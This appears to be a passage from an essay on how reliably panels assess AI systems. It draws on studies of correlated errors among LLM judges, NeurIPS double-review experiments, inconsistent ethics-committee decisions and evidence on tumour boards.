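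In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of the questions. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and the vote gave no way to tell which dissenter to believe. In a joint examination, reviewers could at least ask the dissenter for reasons.

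Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from Google alone. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three most accurate models alone reached 93.3%, so greater independence does not always make up for less accurate judges.

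All these judges answered short questions with known answers, so the numbers do not apply directly to reading long records of an agent's behaviour. The same concern still applies to the Hugging Face investigation, because its analysis agents all ran on one model. If two of them agree, their agreement may add little to what either found alone. Investigators could measure this by planting known faults in some records and checking which faults every agent misses. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes.

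People share mistakes too. From the same data, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, depending on the questions. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that adding people to a panel of AI judges could make the panel's judgements more independent.

### Two committees for the same research paper

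NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would agree. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it in 2021 without telling the committees, and reported on it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

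| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |

The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and it counts these as cases of agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers.

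Much of this disagreement was about merit. After correcting for how strict each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from personal opinion. When the 2021 organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders said in 48% of responses that the paper had been a borderline case with no real disagreement. A conference has to choose among many decent papers, whereas an AI assessor usually has to decide whether a system meets a standard. Two competent teams would therefore probably disagree about a clear safety fault less often than the committees disagreed about papers.

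Other results from 2021 are more relevant to AI assessment. In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Each set therefore flagged only about half of the 42 papers flagged in total. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap to uncertainty about what reviewers should flag, so clearer instructions might help as much as a second committee. Stanford's ethics panel may face the same uncertainty.

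The 2021 conference accepted a paper if either of its two committees recommended it, unless the other found a "fatal flaw". It rejected four papers for this reason. For two others, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, so they jointly set conditions, and the conference eventually accepted both. This resembles a joint examination, but two cases are too few to show that it leads to better decisions.

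Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistent decisions can be wrong. Two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Similarly, two AI evaluators may agree because they rely on the same benchmark.

### One medical trial before twelve ethics committees

Research ethics committees are closer to the review boards that assess AI, because they include both specialists and lay people and decide whether a project may go ahead. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same proposal to 12 UK committees, whose members did not know that other committees were reviewing it. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions, and enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

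Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. One of the three rejected it outright, while the other 11 committees asked for written answers before deciding. The researchers defended opt-out consent each time, so the final split shows that the committees disagreed on principle. Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part in such an exercise, and those that declined might have decided differently.

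Committees also notice different problems. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes of 15 English committees that had reviewed the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine. The committees raised 130 themes, but only eight came up in at least half of the minutes. Nine committees gave provisional approval and six gave an unfavourable opinion. In a second exercise, 20 committees raised 87 themes about a study of sleeping boxes for babies, and 14 of those themes came up in at least half of the committees.

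Many of the themes that only a few committees raised were minor, such as the wording of information sheets. The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers, who might have settled some concerns quickly. The counts therefore do not show that each committee missed more than a hundred serious problems.

Even basic classifications can vary between reviewers. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports that 14 of 18 countries treated a study of brain injuries as purely observational, while the other four considered at least part of it an intervention. An AI developer could face the same problem if one board regards an agent as administrative software and another regards it as a medical tool.

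These studies suggest that a single board's approval of an AI system depends partly on which board reviewed it. Sending every system to two boards would be expensive, but an organisation can send a sample to a second board and compare the two boards' reasons as well as their decisions. If the boards disagree over a principle, as they did over opt-out consent, more testing will not settle the disagreement, and somebody with authority has to set a common rule.

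### Tumour boards and survival

A tumour board is the closest medical example of specialists examining the same case together. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* includes an American study of 149 patients whose cases went to such a board after an earlier assessment. The board changed the interpretation of scans for 45% of patients and of tissue samples for 29%, and it recommended different surgery for 52%.

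The specialists re-examined the original scans and samples instead of relying on earlier reports. An AI panel that receives only a developer's summary cannot correct it by going back to the original evidence. However, a changed plan is not always better, and the study had no comparison group of patients whose doctors reconsidered the case without a board.

*The impact of tumor board on cancer care* summarises a 2008 review of 16 lung cancer studies, which found weak evidence that boards improved survival and stronger evidence that they changed treatment. More patients had surgery or received chemotherapy or radiotherapy intended to cure them. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* describes such meetings as expensive and widely considered indispensable, although researchers do not yet fully understand their effects.

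Survival is hard to compare because doctors choose which patients to discuss. *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer* (Lindblad, Jestin and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,837 Swedish patients, 20% of whose cases were never discussed. Patients in their eighties and those with the most advanced cancer were less likely to be discussed, and they would probably have died sooner anyway.

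*Effect of Case Discussion with Expert Centers on Treatment Outcome* reports that patients with bile duct cancer survived for a median of 8.1 months if their doctors discussed the case with an expert team, and 2.4 months if they did not. At any given time, the risk of death was 47% lower in the first group, or 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for age, the spread of the cancer and other differences. Differences they did not measure, such as general frailty, might account for some of the 31%.

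Researchers at the University of Bonn tried to avoid the problem by matching similar patients. Their paper, *Higher number of multidisciplinary tumor board meetings per case*, covers 454 patients and reports better survival among those with three or more meetings than among those with none. But a patient has to live long enough to have three meetings, which could produce this difference even if the meetings did nothing. *Same-Day Multidisciplinary Clinics for Patients With Newly Diagnosed Adult Solid Tumor Cancer* combines two studies of clinics where patients see several specialists in one day, and reports a 23% lower risk of death. Those patients may also have received treatment sooner, so the benefit may not come from joint decisions.

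Research on tumour boards therefore supports joint examination of AI systems mainly as a way to reconsider evidence and change decisions. Comparisons of AI assessments could suffer from the same selection problem. If companies send only their most dangerous systems to expert panels, those systems may cause more incidents than others even if the panels do excellent work. A fair test would randomly assign similar systems to a panel or a single reviewer. Some would contain planted faults, to measure how many dangers each approach misses, and others would have a long record of safe operation, to measure how often each approach raises a false alarm.
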